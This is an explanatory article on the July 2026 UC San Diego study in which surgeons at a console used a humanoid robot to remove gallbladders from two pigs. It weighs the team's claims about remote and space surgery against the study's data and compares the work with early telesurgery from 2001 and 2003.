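# Remote and space surgery as the aim of the July 2026 humanoid-robot operations on pigs

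## What is telesurgery, and why did the pig operations raise hopes for remote regions and space?

In telesurgery, a surgeon controls a robot to operate on a patient who is somewhere else. It drew new attention on 8 July 2026, when engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) reported in the journal *Nature* that they had used a humanoid robot to remove the gallbladders of two live, anaesthetised pigs. The robot, which the team nicknamed Surgie, was a G1, a general-purpose machine made by the Chinese firm Unitree that is about 1.5 metres tall and weighs 27 kilograms. Human surgeons controlled its every movement from a console, which stood beside the operating table according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. The operations were therefore not telesurgery, but members of the team later said such robots could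 work in remote communities, on battlefields and in space.

### Keyhole surgery and the pivot point

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Surgeons remove it mostly because of gallstones. The operation, called a cholecystectomy, is usually done by laparoscopic or "keyhole" surgery. Surgeons make a few small cuts in the abdomen, pass a tube called a port (or trocar) through each one, and pump in carbon dioxide to lift the abdominal wall off the organs. A camera goes through one port and long, thin instruments go through the others. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of the *Nature* study, describes four ports in each pig, three 5 millimetres wide and one 12 millimetres wide.

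The operation follows a fixed order. The surgeon lifts the gallbladder out of the way with one instrument and uses the others to clear fat and connective tissue from the small triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile ducts. This exposes the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. The surgeon cuts neither until both are free of surrounding tissue and clearly the only structures entering the gallbladder. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety. They wait for it because the main bile duct lies close by and is easy to mistake for the cystic duct, and cutting it is one of the worst injuries the operation can cause. The surgeon then clips and cuts the cystic duct and artery, peels the gallbladder off the liver and removes it through a port.

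Each instrument works as a lever with the port as its fulcrum, so the tip moves right when the handle moves left. The tip travels as far as the handle when half of the shaft is inside the body, and twice as far when two thirds is inside. The instrument can tilt in two directions, slide in and out, and turn about its own axis, but it must not shift sideways where it passes through the abdominal wall, because that could tear the tissue. Engineers call this fixed pivot point the remote center of motion.

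A purpose-built surgical robot such as Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci has an arm whose geometry lets the instrument pivot about only one fixed point, which staff line up with the port before they start. A humanoid's arm has no such mechanism and can push the handle anywhere within reach, so its software must locate the port and restrict the arm to movements that keep the shaft running through it. Liang and colleagues located the ports with printed markers and the camera in the robot's head. Because the animal's breathing moved the ports and the robot's base drifted slightly, the team had to stop and recalibrate several times. These stops matter for any remote use because engineers and surgeons in the room did the repositioning.

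### Console control, autonomy and distance

A surgeon using a da Vinci sees a three-dimensional picture from inside the patient and moves a pair of hand controllers. A computer scales these movements and sends them to the instruments. The San Diego team used the same arrangement, with hand controllers of the type in the da Vinci research kit, a stereo headset for the picture, and a foot pedal that connects the controllers to the tools or disconnects them. The new part was the humanoid robot, which held instruments made for human hands.

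In an autonomous robot, software chooses the movements. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University put an AI model similar to the one behind ChatGPT in charge of a da Vinci and taught it to remove a gallbladder, according to Ars Technica's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (2025). In January 2026, Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) described a Chinese robot that had performed almost all of an operation on a pig by itself, including clamping and cutting the bile duct. Between full autonomy and console control is supervised autonomy, in which the robot carries out a short step by itself while a person sets the goal, watches and can stop it. Surgie had neither full nor supervised autonomy, so in this respect the San Diego operations were well behind what other groups had already done.

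Curl (2026) correctly explained that surgeons controlled the robots, but the article's headline, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, is wrong. One senior surgeon sat at the console in both operations, and another senior surgeon or a clinical fellow assisted at the bedside.

The word "teleoperated" has probably added to the confusion. Teleoperation means that a person directly controls a robot's movements from any distance, and in surgery that distance is nearly always a few metres. It becomes telesurgery only when the surgeon is in a different place from the patient. A surgeon at a console in the same room can scrub in and finish the operation by hand. When the surgeon is in another city, the bedside team has to be able to deal with a failed robot or a lost connection, as well as placing ports, changing instruments and giving anaesthesia.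 In San Diego the bedside team also clipped the duct and the artery by hand, because the robot had no clip applier it could use.

The San Diego system could in principle be operated from far away, because its console and robot already exchanged commands over a computer network, using a common open-source robotics package called ROS 2. But a connection inside one building adds almost no delay and rarely drops out, so the fact that it worked well there is only weak evidence that a satellite link or the public internet would too.

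### Three measures of delay

Anyone who reads about telesurgery soon meets figures in milliseconds, and they are often not comparable, because researchers time different things.

Control delay is the time between the surgeon's hand movement and the robot's. Liang and colleagues filmed their system at 120 frames per second and found a control delay of about 156 milliseconds. One cycle of the control computer took only about 24 milliseconds, so most of the delay must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the communication and the robot's motors and joints.

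Network round trip is the time a signal takes to travel from console to robot and back, excluding delays in the machines. A telecommunications engineer would quote this figure, but it can be very low even when the surgeon is struggling with a slow robot or video system.

Full-loop delay is the time from the surgeon's hand movement until the surgeon sees its result on the screen. It includes the control delay and the time to capture the picture, send it back and display it. Surgeons experience this full delay because they use the picture to guide their next movement.

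Suppose that engineers connected the San Diego console to its robot over a network with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, split equally between the two directions. The command crosses the network once, so the control delay would rise by 50 milliseconds, to about 206. The full-loop delay also includes the picture's trip back, so it would rise by 100 milliseconds, to more than 256. A journalist could accurately report the delay as 100, about 206 or more than 256 milliseconds.

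Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a delay below 150 milliseconds counts as desirable for conventional surgical robots. The humanoid, Surgie, had a delay of 156 milliseconds, slightly above that threshold even before distance added to it. The Next Web wrote that "these robots" lag by hundreds of milliseconds, but the preprint gives that range for the end-to-end delay of other humanoid systems.

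### What the team said about remote regions and space

Two of the study's senior authors made most of the statements about distant places. In UC San Diego's news release, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the robotics engineer Michael Yip pictured the robots in remote communities that have trouble finding staff, and in search-and-rescue situations that need a lot of field medicine at short notice. Yip spoke of "remotely operated and autonomous" humanoids together, so it is unclear whether a distant surgeon or the robot's own software would do the work.

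Shanglei Liu, a colorectal surgeon, went further in the same release and called the robot easy to deploy "anywhere from rural areas, to the battlefield, and even to space". Two days after publication, in ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), Liu gave the more modest examples of a ship, a village, and a small operating environment away from the major cities. Later that month, Cockerill (2026) reported in *World First*, an article for the news site ScienceAlert, that Liu had suggested such robots could be useful in space, and put the idea in the headline.

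Each time, Liu argues that a humanoid is smaller, costs less and is easier to move than a purpose-built surgical robot. UC San Diego gives the weight of specialized systems as about 1,800 pounds (some 820 kilograms) and that of Surgie as 60 pounds. This is a serious argument for using a humanoid in a ship's sickbay or a spacecraft, where weight is tightly limited. But it is weaker than the figures suggest, because the 60 pounds cover only the robot. With either robot, the camera system, gas supply, anaesthesia equipment and instruments have to travel too, as do the people who use them.

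The argument also addresses only how to get a robot to a distant place, while telesurgery requires controlling the robot once it is there. The surgeons were more reserved about this, and they described signal delay even with the robot in the same room. Liu told Cockerill that the work felt like the early days of robotic surgery, with shared limitations that included signal delay, colliding instruments and constant repositioning. Ryan Broderick, interim head of UCSD's Center for the Future of Surgery, told Cockerill there was "some notable latency", which Broderick thought normal for a proof of concept.

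The project took nine months to get from the first idea to the pig operations, whereas the first surgical robots needed decades to reach live pigs, so Liu expects the rest of the development to be correspondingly quick. That may be right about the machine. But the team had a head start over the developers of those first robots, because it could use a commercial humanoid, commercial instruments with bendable tips, and a console design that others had worked out long before. The nine months were spent joining these parts together, so they are weak evidence of how long it will take to develop the parts that do not exist yet.

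### What the study covered

Liang and colleagues make a different case in the main text of their preprint. They cite the shortage of hospital staff and the growing demand for care, and add that existing surgical robots are expensive and need more space than most operating rooms were built to provide. They hope that humanoids will bring robotic surgery to hospitals with few resources and, in one phrase near the end, "beyond traditional operating rooms". They do not discuss spaceflight, and they did not test the system over a long distance. They plan to reduce the delay users perceive, track the pivot point better, and try larger humanoids, other kinds of operation, longer operations and more autonomy, but their plans do not include a long-distance trial.

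According to the preprint, a human assistant did most of the bedside work in both operations, and a second humanoid held the camera and pulled tissue aside only briefly during the first. UC San Diego describes one of the operations as the work of two humanoids side by side, and ABC News and The Next Web repeated this. The difference matters for remote clinics, which would need fewer skilled people if a second robot could replace the human assistant.

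The team was interested in remote surgery before reporters asked about it. In *LapSurgie*, an earlier preprint from the same laboratory, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) began with patients in rural and poorly equipped hospitals who have no access to robotic surgery. They reviewed two existing answers: telementoring, in which a distant expert advises the local surgeon, and fully remote telesurgery. They objected to both because a connection is of no use to a hospital that cannot buy, house and run the robot, and they proposed the humanoid as a way round that obstacle. The research they cited on coping with delayed signals included several papers that Yip had co-written. However, the experiments in *LapSurgie* were bench tests in which volunteers moved rubber rings between pegs, and they did not involve a long-distance connection either.

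Yip has another reason for being interested in humanoids. UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now*, about Yip's July 2025 perspective article in *Science Robotics*, presents them as an answer to full waiting rooms, exhausted doctors and cancelled operations. Busy city hospitals have these problems as much as remote ones do.

UC San Diego wrote that the team is working to improve latency "as the team explores longer-distance operations to remote communities". The university did not name a distance, partner hospital or date for these operations, and did not mention space in connection with them. By latency it meant the control delay, the time between the surgeon's movement of the controller and the robot's movement. Better motors and software can shorten the part of that delay that arises in the machines, which leaves room for more network delay, but they cannot shorten the time the signal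 takes to travel.

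## How does the humanoid operate, and how well did it do?

The system that removed the two gallbladders grew out of earlier work at the same university. The nickname Surgie goes back to *Humanoids in Hospitals*, a project in which researchers remotely operated a Unitree G1 to perform a range of clinical tasks. In *LapSurgie*, the October 2025 preprint, Liang and colleagues gave the robot keyhole instruments and worked out how to control them. The pig operations used the same type of hand controller, the same brand of instrument and nearly the same mathematics.

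### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument tip

Motors on a da Vinci robot's arm pull cables that run down the instrument's shaft and bend its tip, so the instrument has no handle. The G1 has no such mechanism, so the team bought LivsMed's ArtiSential hand tools, whose tips bend like a small wrist when a surgeon bends the handle against the shaft. These "wristed" tools contain no motors, and American regulators have cleared them for surgeons to use by hand. The team built a mount that fixes the handle to the robot's hand, and added a small motor that moves the finger holes to open and close the jaws.

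The robot therefore holds only the handle, while the port holds the shaft. The angle between the handle and the shaft depends on where the hand is relative to the port, and the tip bends by twice that angle. If the robot raises its hand without turning it, the shaft swings about the port and the tip bends, even if the surgeon didn't want it to.

The software untangles these movements many times a second using a geometric model of the instrument. It calculates the positions of the hand and handle from the angles of the robot's joints, then traces the shaft from the handle through the pivot point to find the position of the tip. It uses the bend at the handle to calculate which way the tip is pointing.

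The surgeon's controllers specify where the tip should be and which way it should point, so the software must work backwards to the handle position. It runs the model repeatedly to find the handle position whose predicted tip comes closest to the wanted one. It penalises candidates that miss the target, point in the wrong direction, or bend the handle by more than 45 degrees, the limit the team set for the instrument. Adding the fixed offset between handle and wrist to the best candidate gives the wrist pose that the arm must reach.

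All this depends on how accurately the head camera and the printed markers locate the pivot point. A mistake at this stage grows on its way to the tip, as the model's formula for the tip position makes clear:

tip = handle + (L ÷ d) × (pivot − handle)

Here L is the length of the whole shaft and d is the length outside the body, between the handle and the port. If the shaft is 300 millimetres long and 100 millimetres of it are outside, L ÷ d is 3. If the port is 2 millimetres to the left of the position the software uses, the tip will then be 6 millimetres to the left of where the surgeon wanted it. With half of the shaft outside the body, the same error would shift the tip by 4 millimetres. The robot therefore needs a more accurate port position as the instrument goes deeper.

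Errors in the handle's position also grow at the tip, but by a smaller factor, (L ÷ d) − 1. In the example with 100 millimetres outside, a handle 2 millimetres too far left puts the tip 4 millimetres too far right.

A surgeon who can see the instrument tip on the screen can easily correct a steady offset, but it is harder to correct one that keeps changing, and the ports move slightly as the animal breathes. The team smoothed the estimated port positions over time so that a sudden jump in the estimate would not jerk the instrument. The surgeon stopped whenever the estimate drifted too far, the picture deteriorated, or an instrument behaved unexpectedly. The robot then held the instruments steady while the team checked the system.

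### Lines and circles

Before the pig operations, the team measured how well the robot could follow simple shapes. Its root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.30 millimetres on straight lines and 10.40 millimetres on circles.

Part of the eightfold difference between the line and circle scores may come from how the team calculated them. For a line, the team found the straight line that best fitted the robot's path and measured the scatter around it. A perfectly straight line in the wrong place or at the wrong angle would therefore get an excellent score. For a circle, the team fixed the radius in advance and fitted only the plane and the centre, so a perfectly round circle whose radius was 10 millimetres too small would get an error score of about 10 millimetres.

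So the 1.30 millimetres measure steadiness, not how close the instrument will come to its target. The circle figure, which includes errors of size, is more worrying because it is twice the width of the 5-millimetre ports. A surgeon watching the screen can correct some of this error, but with a control delay of about 156 milliseconds.

### Rings

The team then compared the humanoid with a da Vinci and with hand-held instruments in two surgical training exercises. Each participant tried all three, in random order, after about five minutes of practice on each.

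Six surgeons and twelve novices without medical training did the ring transfer. They lifted a small rubber ring off a peg with one instrument, passed it to the other instrument and put it on the opposite peg, then did the same with a second ring. The team timed them and gave penalty points for errors, from two for a failed pick-up to five for a dropped ring. The da Vinci in this exercise was the research kit, a version for engineering laboratories.

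Thirteen surgeons, eight junior and five senior, did the peg transfer, a standard test of moving six small objects across a board and back. This time the humanoid was compared with a da Vinci Xi, a commercial surgical robot that hospitals use.

| Exercise | Method | Mean time | Mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring transfer | By hand | 64 seconds | 7.03 penalty points |
| Ring transfer | Humanoid | 75 seconds | 4.53 penalty points |
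| Ring transfer | Research da Vinci | 43 seconds | 4.59 penalty points |
| Peg transfer | By hand | 878 seconds | about 17 errors |
| Peg transfer | Humanoid | 560 seconds | 6.25 errors |
| Peg transfer | da Vinci Xi | 118 seconds | 1.33 errors |

In the ring transfer, participants made significantly fewer errors with the humanoid than by hand (p = 0.014). The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Participants made about as many errors with the humanoid as with the research da Vinci (p = 0.92), but they took 32 seconds longer with the humanoid, a significant difference (p < 0.001). They were also about 10 seconds slower with the humanoid than by hand, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

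The tie on errors is the humanoid's best result against any da Vinci, and it is partly due to the scoring. Participants failed fewer pick-ups and stretched and dropped fewer rings with the research da Vinci than with the humanoid. But they also bumped into things more often, 7.44 times on average against 3.33, and the three-point penalty for each collision cancelled out their advantage. With a lower collision penalty, the da Vinci would have won on errors.

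The ring-transfer study evidently reuses the novices' results from *LapSurgie* and adds more surgeons, so it is not a fresh confirmation of the earlier findings. *LapSurgie* had 14 participants, two surgeons and twelve novices, and the novices' average times and error scores are identical to the second decimal place in both studies. The descriptions do differ on the number of trials per person, which is eight in *LapSurgie* and six in the later preprint. Liang and colleagues concluded in *LapSurgie* that the humanoid significantly outperformed manual operation, but their p-values for errors were 0.091 for the novices and 0.109 for the two surgeons, which miss the usual threshold for significance. The difference in errors reached that threshold only in the enlarged group of 18.

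### Pegs

In the peg transfer, surgeons took almost five times as long with the humanoid as with the da Vinci Xi and made between four and five times as many errors. Both differences were significant (p = 0.001 for time and 0.004 for errors). Surgeons were faster with the humanoid than with hand-held instruments (p = 0.021) and made fewer errors (p = 0.001). The team suggests that the gap to the da Vinci was wider than in the ring transfer because the Xi is a mature commercial product and the research kit is not. The peg transfer also requires more varied wrist movements, which may have exposed weaknesses that the ring transfer did not.

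Examiners normally allow 300 seconds for this test and subtract the time taken and ten points per error from 300. By that formula, the average result would be about 168 points for the da Vinci and about minus 320 for the humanoid. Because so many results would have been negative, the team instead scored each trial from 0 to 100, with 0 as the worst result anyone achieved and 100 as the best. On this scale, the da Vinci scored 97.67, the humanoid 85.39 and manual operation 70.47.

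These numbers make the humanoid look closer to the da Vinci than it was, because a few extremely slow trials stretch the scale and leave the other scores clustered near the top. The senior surgeons took 273 seconds with the humanoid and 78 with the da Vinci, yet their scores were only five points apart (93.57 and 98.69). Among the seniors alone, the difference in time narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062), but this means very little because the team's test cannot give a lower value with five people.

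The averages for junior and senior surgeons are consistent with the overall averages only if the team left out two juniors' results for manual operation and one junior's result for each robot. The team calculated its scores from "valid trials", so the omitted results may have come from unfinished attempts. If so, the true averages, especially for manual operation, were even worse than those in the table.

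The five senior surgeons also rated the work on several scales, including mental demand (2.0 with the da Vinci, 5.4 with the humanoid and 8.8 by hand) and frustration (1.4, 4.2 and 8.6). On both, they rated the humanoid about halfway between the da Vinci and operating by hand.

### How hard was the manual test?

In the table, trained surgeons working by hand took an average of almost 15 minutes on an exercise with a five-minute limit, and junior surgeons took more than 20.

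The instruments are probably the explanation. In these studies, "by hand" meant using wristed hand tools like those the robot held. Liang and colleagues describe such tools as very difficult to use without extensive training, and the participants had five minutes' practice. In *Comparison of learning curves and cross-over effects using articulating laparoscopic instruments*, researchers randomly assigned 53 medical students to train on a simulator with either wristed or standard instruments. The students with wristed instruments learned the peg transfer more slowly, and when all the students used both kinds at the end, they took longer with the wristed ones.

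The exercise takes less time with ordinary instruments. The students in *Learning curve of surgical novices using the single-port platform SymphonX* needed 299 seconds for their first peg transfer with conventional keyhole instruments and 208 seconds for their third, which was faster than the San Diego team's senior surgeons were with the humanoid. Novices with more training were much faster still. In *Laparoscopy training of novices with complex curved instruments using 2D- and 3D-visualization*, they took about 50 seconds with straight instruments and 65 with curved ones at the end of their course. Laboratories run the exercise somewhat differently, so these comparisons are rough, but the difference between 208 seconds and 20 minutes is too large to be explained by details of the set-up.

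The humanoid made an awkward wristed instrument easier to use. This is an achievement, because a wristed tip is one of the main things surgeons pay for in a da Vinci. But hospitals without a surgical robot do keyhole operations with ordinary straight instruments, and the team did not compare the humanoid with those.

### The two operations

In the pig operations, surgeons placed the ports as they would for a conventional robot. The team moved the humanoid up to the table and adjusted it until its instruments lined up with the ports. The robot wore a harness as a precaution. A veterinarian managed the anaesthesia, and an assistant at the bedside moved the camera, held tissue aside and cleaned the lens.

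| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Active console time (minutes:seconds) | 56:15 | 31:59 |
| Robot start to first dissection | 4:31 | 2:12 |
| First dissection to critical view of safety | 15:42 | 6:19 |
| Critical view to end of clipping | 4:04 | 3:19 |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 |
| Robot deployments | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than 1 minute | 7 | 4 |

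The surgeon completed both operations without converting to conventional keyhole or open surgery. The team had planned to convert if the animal became unstable, if the surgeon could not see or move well enough to continue safely, or if the robot's technical limits made it unsafe to finish. The first operation had no major complications. In the second, a little bile leaked and the liver bled slightly where the gallbladder had been attached. The surgeons dealt with this by suction and by sealing the tissue with electric current. Both are common minor events when human surgeons remove gallbladders.

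"Without conversion" needs a qualification because a human did the clipping with ordinary keyhole instruments. The team moved one of the robot's arms aside for this and treated the clipping as part of the procedure. Clipping takes only a few minutes, but a misplaced instrument can do the most lasting harm during this step, and the humanoid has not yet attempted it in a live animal.

The console times exclude the pauses during which the team recalibrated the robot, moved it or changed its instruments, so the operations lasted longer than those times. UC San Diego wrote that the procedures took much longer than they would have with existing surgical robots. It also gave Liu's comparison with the first robotic keyhole operation, which took six hours, whereas surgeons now need 30 minutes. Because the second pig's 31:59 is only console time, its closeness to those 30 minutes doesn't show that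 the humanoid has nearly caught up.

Some of the reported times and pauses are also unclear. In the first operation the four stages add up to the console time, so the total must include the roughly four minutes that ended with a human doing the clipping. In the second they add up to 34:58, three minutes more than the stated total, so at least one figure must be wrong or cover something different. The team writes that redeploying the robot typically took at least three minutes and counted as a long pause, yet the first operation had eight deployments and only two long pauses. Perhaps most of the deployments were quicker than usual, or took place before the surgeon had started.

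The team could fairly soon reduce one cause of the pauses, changing instruments, which typically took three minutes or more each time. *A Rapid Instrument Exchange System for Humanoid Robots in Minimally Invasive Surgery* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a docking rack, built for the same model of robot, that let experienced operators change an instrument in 48 seconds, though only on a bench.

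Everything was faster in the second operation, and the number of deployments halved. This is encouraging, but two animals are too few to show whether the improvement came from practice or from luck, such as an easier gallbladder or a better position for the robot. The number of long pauses, the area that most needs improvement, rose from two to three.

### The same robot in a sinus operation

Another team had used a G1 in a surgical procedure before the San Diego team did. In February 2026, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* that a G1 had held the endoscopic camera while a surgeon opened a cadaver's sphenoid sinus, a cavity deep behind the nose. The surgeon did all the cutting by hand. A researcher wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the robot's right arm, to which the group had fixed the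 camera with a 3D-printed adapter.

The robot kept the picture steady throughout, without visible drift or tremor. The task was very different from those in San Diego, which required repeated recalibration. The cadaver did not breathe, the group had secured the robot to a chair so that only its upper body could move, and the robot had to position a camera, which is much more forgiving than dissecting around a bile duct.

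In an interview afterwards the surgeon, who had more than 15 years' experience of such operations, called the performance better than expected but far below the standard of a human assistant. The robot took up the middle of the narrow passage, whereas a human assistant would have kept the endoscope to one side to leave room for the instruments. More seriously, it sometimes pressed on the surrounding tissue hard enough to be visible in the endoscope's picture, and the surgeon thought this would put a living patient at risk. The operator could not feel the pressure through the controls. Cho and colleagues had only one cadaver and one surgeon's opinion to go on, and they leave open whether the robot, the controls or the operator's inexperience caused these problems.

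### The publicity and the preprint

Several of the statements that made the San Diego operations famous do not agree with the team's own account of them.

A second robot helped only briefly, in the first operation, but UC San Diego credited the second operation to two robots. The university's photograph of two humanoids side by side at the table is genuine and shows that brief episode. The Next Web wrote that the operations "escalated" from one robot to two. The American College of Surgeons, in *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026), also said that "a remote surgeon" controlled the pair, although the surgeon was beside the table. Cockerill, who interviewed the surgeons, correctly reported that a second robot helped only briefly.

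The faster second operation had a human assistant from beginning to end. Readers who believe the press release's error will assume that this was the operation with two robots, and that the robot assistant may have helped speed it up.

UC San Diego also reported Liu as saying that a procedure with a teleoperated humanoid is "just as precise" as one with a surgical robot. The ring transfer results partly support this, since participants made about as many errors with the humanoid as with the research da Vinci. The peg transfer results, which compared the humanoid with a machine that hospitals use, contradict it. In discussing the bench tests, the team lists control delay, limited reach and sensitivity to calibration drift as gaps between the humanoid and established surgical robots. The study has no direct evidence about the precision of a whole procedure, because nobody operated on a pig with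 a da Vinci for comparison.

The surgeons' impressions were more favorable than the measurements. Broderick told Cockerill that the humanoid "felt very similar to operating with commercially available robotics", and UC San Diego wrote that controlling a humanoid feels more natural, especially for people without training on specialized systems. Participants in the user studies found the controls less intuitive than a da Vinci's and complained of the slow response. These views are compatible. Broderick may well have found the console familiar because it uses da Vinci controllers, and a surgeon who helped develop a machine will be more used to its quirks than a volunteer with five minutes' practice.

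Sources differ on who operated the robot. UC San Diego wrote that Liu "teleoperated the robot during the study", but the caption on its console photograph names Broderick. In Healthcare in Europe's *Humanoid robot team shows promise for surgery*, a reprint of the same press release, the caption under the console photograph names Liu. Cockerill identifies Broderick as the surgeon who operated the robot on the pigs and quotes Broderick's account of doing so. Broderick therefore more likely performed the operations, and Liu may have controlled the robot in other parts of the study. According to the preprint, which does not name the surgeon, the same senior surgeon was at the console both times. That surgeon's growing familiarity with the robot may therefore account for some of the 24-minute difference between the operations.

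## Which operations first showed that a surgeon could work from far away?

A quarter of a century before the humanoid operations, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladders of six pigs in France. On 7 September 2001 they did the same for a woman in Strasbourg, which began long-distance surgery on people. The humanoid's first operation on a live animal, in San Diego in 2026, was also a gallbladder removal, but the surgeon sat beside the operating table.

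### Before 2001

The American military funded the forerunner of today's surgical robots because it wanted surgeons to treat wounded soldiers without going near the fighting. George, Brand and colleagues (2018) write in *Origins of Robotic Surgery* that the robot was to ride in an armoured vehicle with the casualty and a medic, while the surgeon worked from a field hospital. At the first demonstration, in 1993, the console stood in a tent 30 metres from the patient, a mannequin filled with pig intestines. By 1996 a microwave link had extended the distance to 5 kilometres. SRI International, the research institute that built the prototype, never intended it for use on patients. It licensed the technology to Intuitive Surgical, whose da Vinci system came to dominate robotic surgery at close range.

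Before 2001, a few doctors had treated patients from a distance in small needle procedures. In Milan in 1995, the urologist Enrico Pisani took a prostate biopsy from a patient 5 kilometres away, according to *Telemedicine Applications in the Era of COVID-19*. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* reports that by 2001 a surgeon in Baltimore had guided a needle into the kidney of a patient in Rome over an ordinary telephone line.

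A surgeon inserting a needle moves it along one line and can pause if the signal is late, but removing an organ takes much longer and requires constant small corrections close to ducts and vessels. Brower (2002) reported in *The cutting edge in surgery* that specialists thought signal delay ruled out remote organ removal beyond about 500 kilometres.

### New York to Strasbourg, 2001

Jacques Marescaux, of the European Institute of Telesurgery in Strasbourg, led the team that disproved this. The team used ZEUS, a robot from the Californian company Computer Motion with two arms for instruments and a third for the camera. CancerNetwork reported that engineers split a standard ZEUS, shipping the arms to France and setting up the console in New York, with a computer at each end to manage the traffic between them.

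*Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2002) reports that France Telecom reserved 10 megabits per second for the surgeons on a fibre-optic network, with an identical line as backup. The data controlling the robot's movements took up only a twentieth of this capacity but had high priority, and the video took up most of the rest. The surgeons had hoped to work from a major American hospital, but most hospitals had no access to such a network, so they worked from a telecommunications building in Manhattan.

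The team rehearsed on pigs for about a year. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the team removed six gallbladders, with the surgeons in New York and the pigs in France, and that every attempt succeeded. Brower wrote that the team used the trials to find and solve problems, mainly with the clarity of the picture.

The patient was a 68-year-old woman with gallstones. Michel Gagner, one of the surgeons in New York, told the Canadian Medical Association's journal, CMAJ, that the team chose her because she was thin and otherwise healthy, had never had surgery and did not need urgent treatment.

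The team in Strasbourg inflated her abdomen, placed the ports and set up the robot. The surgeons in New York then freed the cystic duct and artery and peeled the gallbladder off the liver, while their colleagues at the bedside held tissue out of the way and applied the clips. The two groups used a telephone line to coordinate the electric current that seals small vessels. A surgeon in Strasbourg took the gallbladder out, and two surgeons there were ready throughout to stop the robot.

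This division of work is very close to the one in San Diego, except that ZEUS held the camera, whereas people mostly held it for the humanoid.

Setup took 16 minutes and the operation took 54, including about ten for changing instruments. There was no bleeding, and the network lost no data. The woman left hospital after 48 hours and was back to her usual activities within two weeks. All three surgeons in New York gave the operation ten out of ten for safety, but they were rating their own work, and the team had picked the patient because she was low-risk. One success proves that a surgeon can operate from far away, but it provides very little evidence about how often such operations would go wrong.

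The delay stayed at 155 milliseconds throughout, and the Japan Times' *First ever surgery employing remote robots is performed* (2001) makes clear that this was the full-loop delay. The network's round trip of more than 14,000 kilometres took only 78 to 80 milliseconds, according to *Fiber-optics make telesurgery first* (2002), and coding the video and converting signals took the rest. Gagner told CMAJ that an engineer had cut the delay from about 400 milliseconds to 66 during the pig trials, but he was probably describing only the part of the delay that affects commands to the robot.

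The humanoid's control delay alone was as long as the full round-trip delay across the Atlantic in 2001, even though its console was in the same room.

The operation was expensive, but accounts of its cost conflict. Brower put the total at more than €1 million. George and colleagues, who include Marescaux, wrote that telecommunications alone cost over $1 million, which the telephone company donated. But in 2002 Marescaux and colleagues estimated that a hospital could rent such a line for $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and that the robot cost about $1 million. The larger figures probably include development work. If so, later operations would have cost less.

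### Hamilton to North Bay, 2003

The Canadian surgeon Mehran Anvari set out to show that an ordinary hospital could repeat the transatlantic operation, despite critics' doubts. On 28 February 2003, his teaching hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, began a remote surgery service for North Bay General Hospital, about 400 kilometres to the north, and performed two operations on the first day.

*Establishment of the World's First Telerobotic Remote Surgical Service* (Anvari, McKinley and Stein, 2005) reports on the first 21 patients. Thirteen had a fundoplication, in which the surgeon wraps the top of the stomach around the gullet to stop acid reflux. Six had part of the bowel removed, and two had a hernia repaired. Most of these operations are harder than removing a gallbladder, and the fundoplications require a lot of stitching.

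The robot was again a ZEUS, but the connection was one that any large customer could rent, a private channel on a commercial network that also carried traffic for banks and government offices. The surgical signals had priority over all other traffic. The surgeon in Hamilton worked with a full-loop delay of 135 to 140 milliseconds. Only 14 of these came from the network, and the rest came from compressing and decompressing the video. This is why the delay was only slightly shorter than in the Strasbourg operation, even though North Bay was less than a tenth as far from the console as Strasbourg had been.

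Later accounts give longer delays. Practical Patient Care puts most delays at 150 to 200 milliseconds, with some above 250. Eveleth's BBC article gives 175 milliseconds and calls that imperceptible. Anvari and colleagues wrote that the delay was noticeable but the surgeon adapted to it without difficulty.

Craig McKinley, a fully qualified surgeon who had learned advanced keyhole techniques in short courses and mentoring sessions, stood at the bedside in North Bay. McKinley set up the robot's arms with a technician's help and also operated. In half of the fundoplications, McKinley did most of the dissection and stitching while Anvari assisted from Hamilton, and in the other half they swapped roles. In the bowel operations, Anvari freed the bowel with the robot, and McKinley then cut out the diseased part through a small incision.

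No patient had a serious complication during surgery, and none needed open surgery instead. Three incidents show why a surgeon had to be there all the same:

- During the first bowel operation the signal faltered. The surgeon in Hamilton switched to the backup line in less than a second and carried on.
- In two patients the robot's grasper tore the outer layer of the bowel. Both tears were in a section that the surgeons were about to remove, so they did no harm.
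- In the fifteenth operation the team tried placing the robot's arms on the patient's other side. The instruments then seemed to the distant surgeon to move the wrong way, and McKinley finished by hand with Anvari's advice.

The third of these would count as a failure in a study of the robot, even though it was not converted to open surgery. In a hospital without a keyhole surgeon, the patient would have been in trouble.

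Anvari and colleagues had booked one operation a week. They planned to extend the service to Quebec and the Arctic, and hoped to link eight teaching hospitals with 32 rural communities within three years. But *Remote telepresence surgery* (2007) gives the total as 22 operations, one more than the 2005 report, and Practical Patient Care dates the last of them to 2005.

The service most likely ended because its robot, ZEUS, was discontinued. Computer Motion and Intuitive Surgical had been suing each other over patents, and they merged in 2003, the year the service began. George and colleagues write that the merged company phased ZEUS out shortly afterwards. A hospital cannot build a network of 40 sites with a robot that is no longer made. Money was also short. The Wire Report's *Early days of remote surgery over broadband* (2007) described funding for wide-scale remote surgery in Canada as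 "still a very distant reality".

### Why little followed for more than a decade

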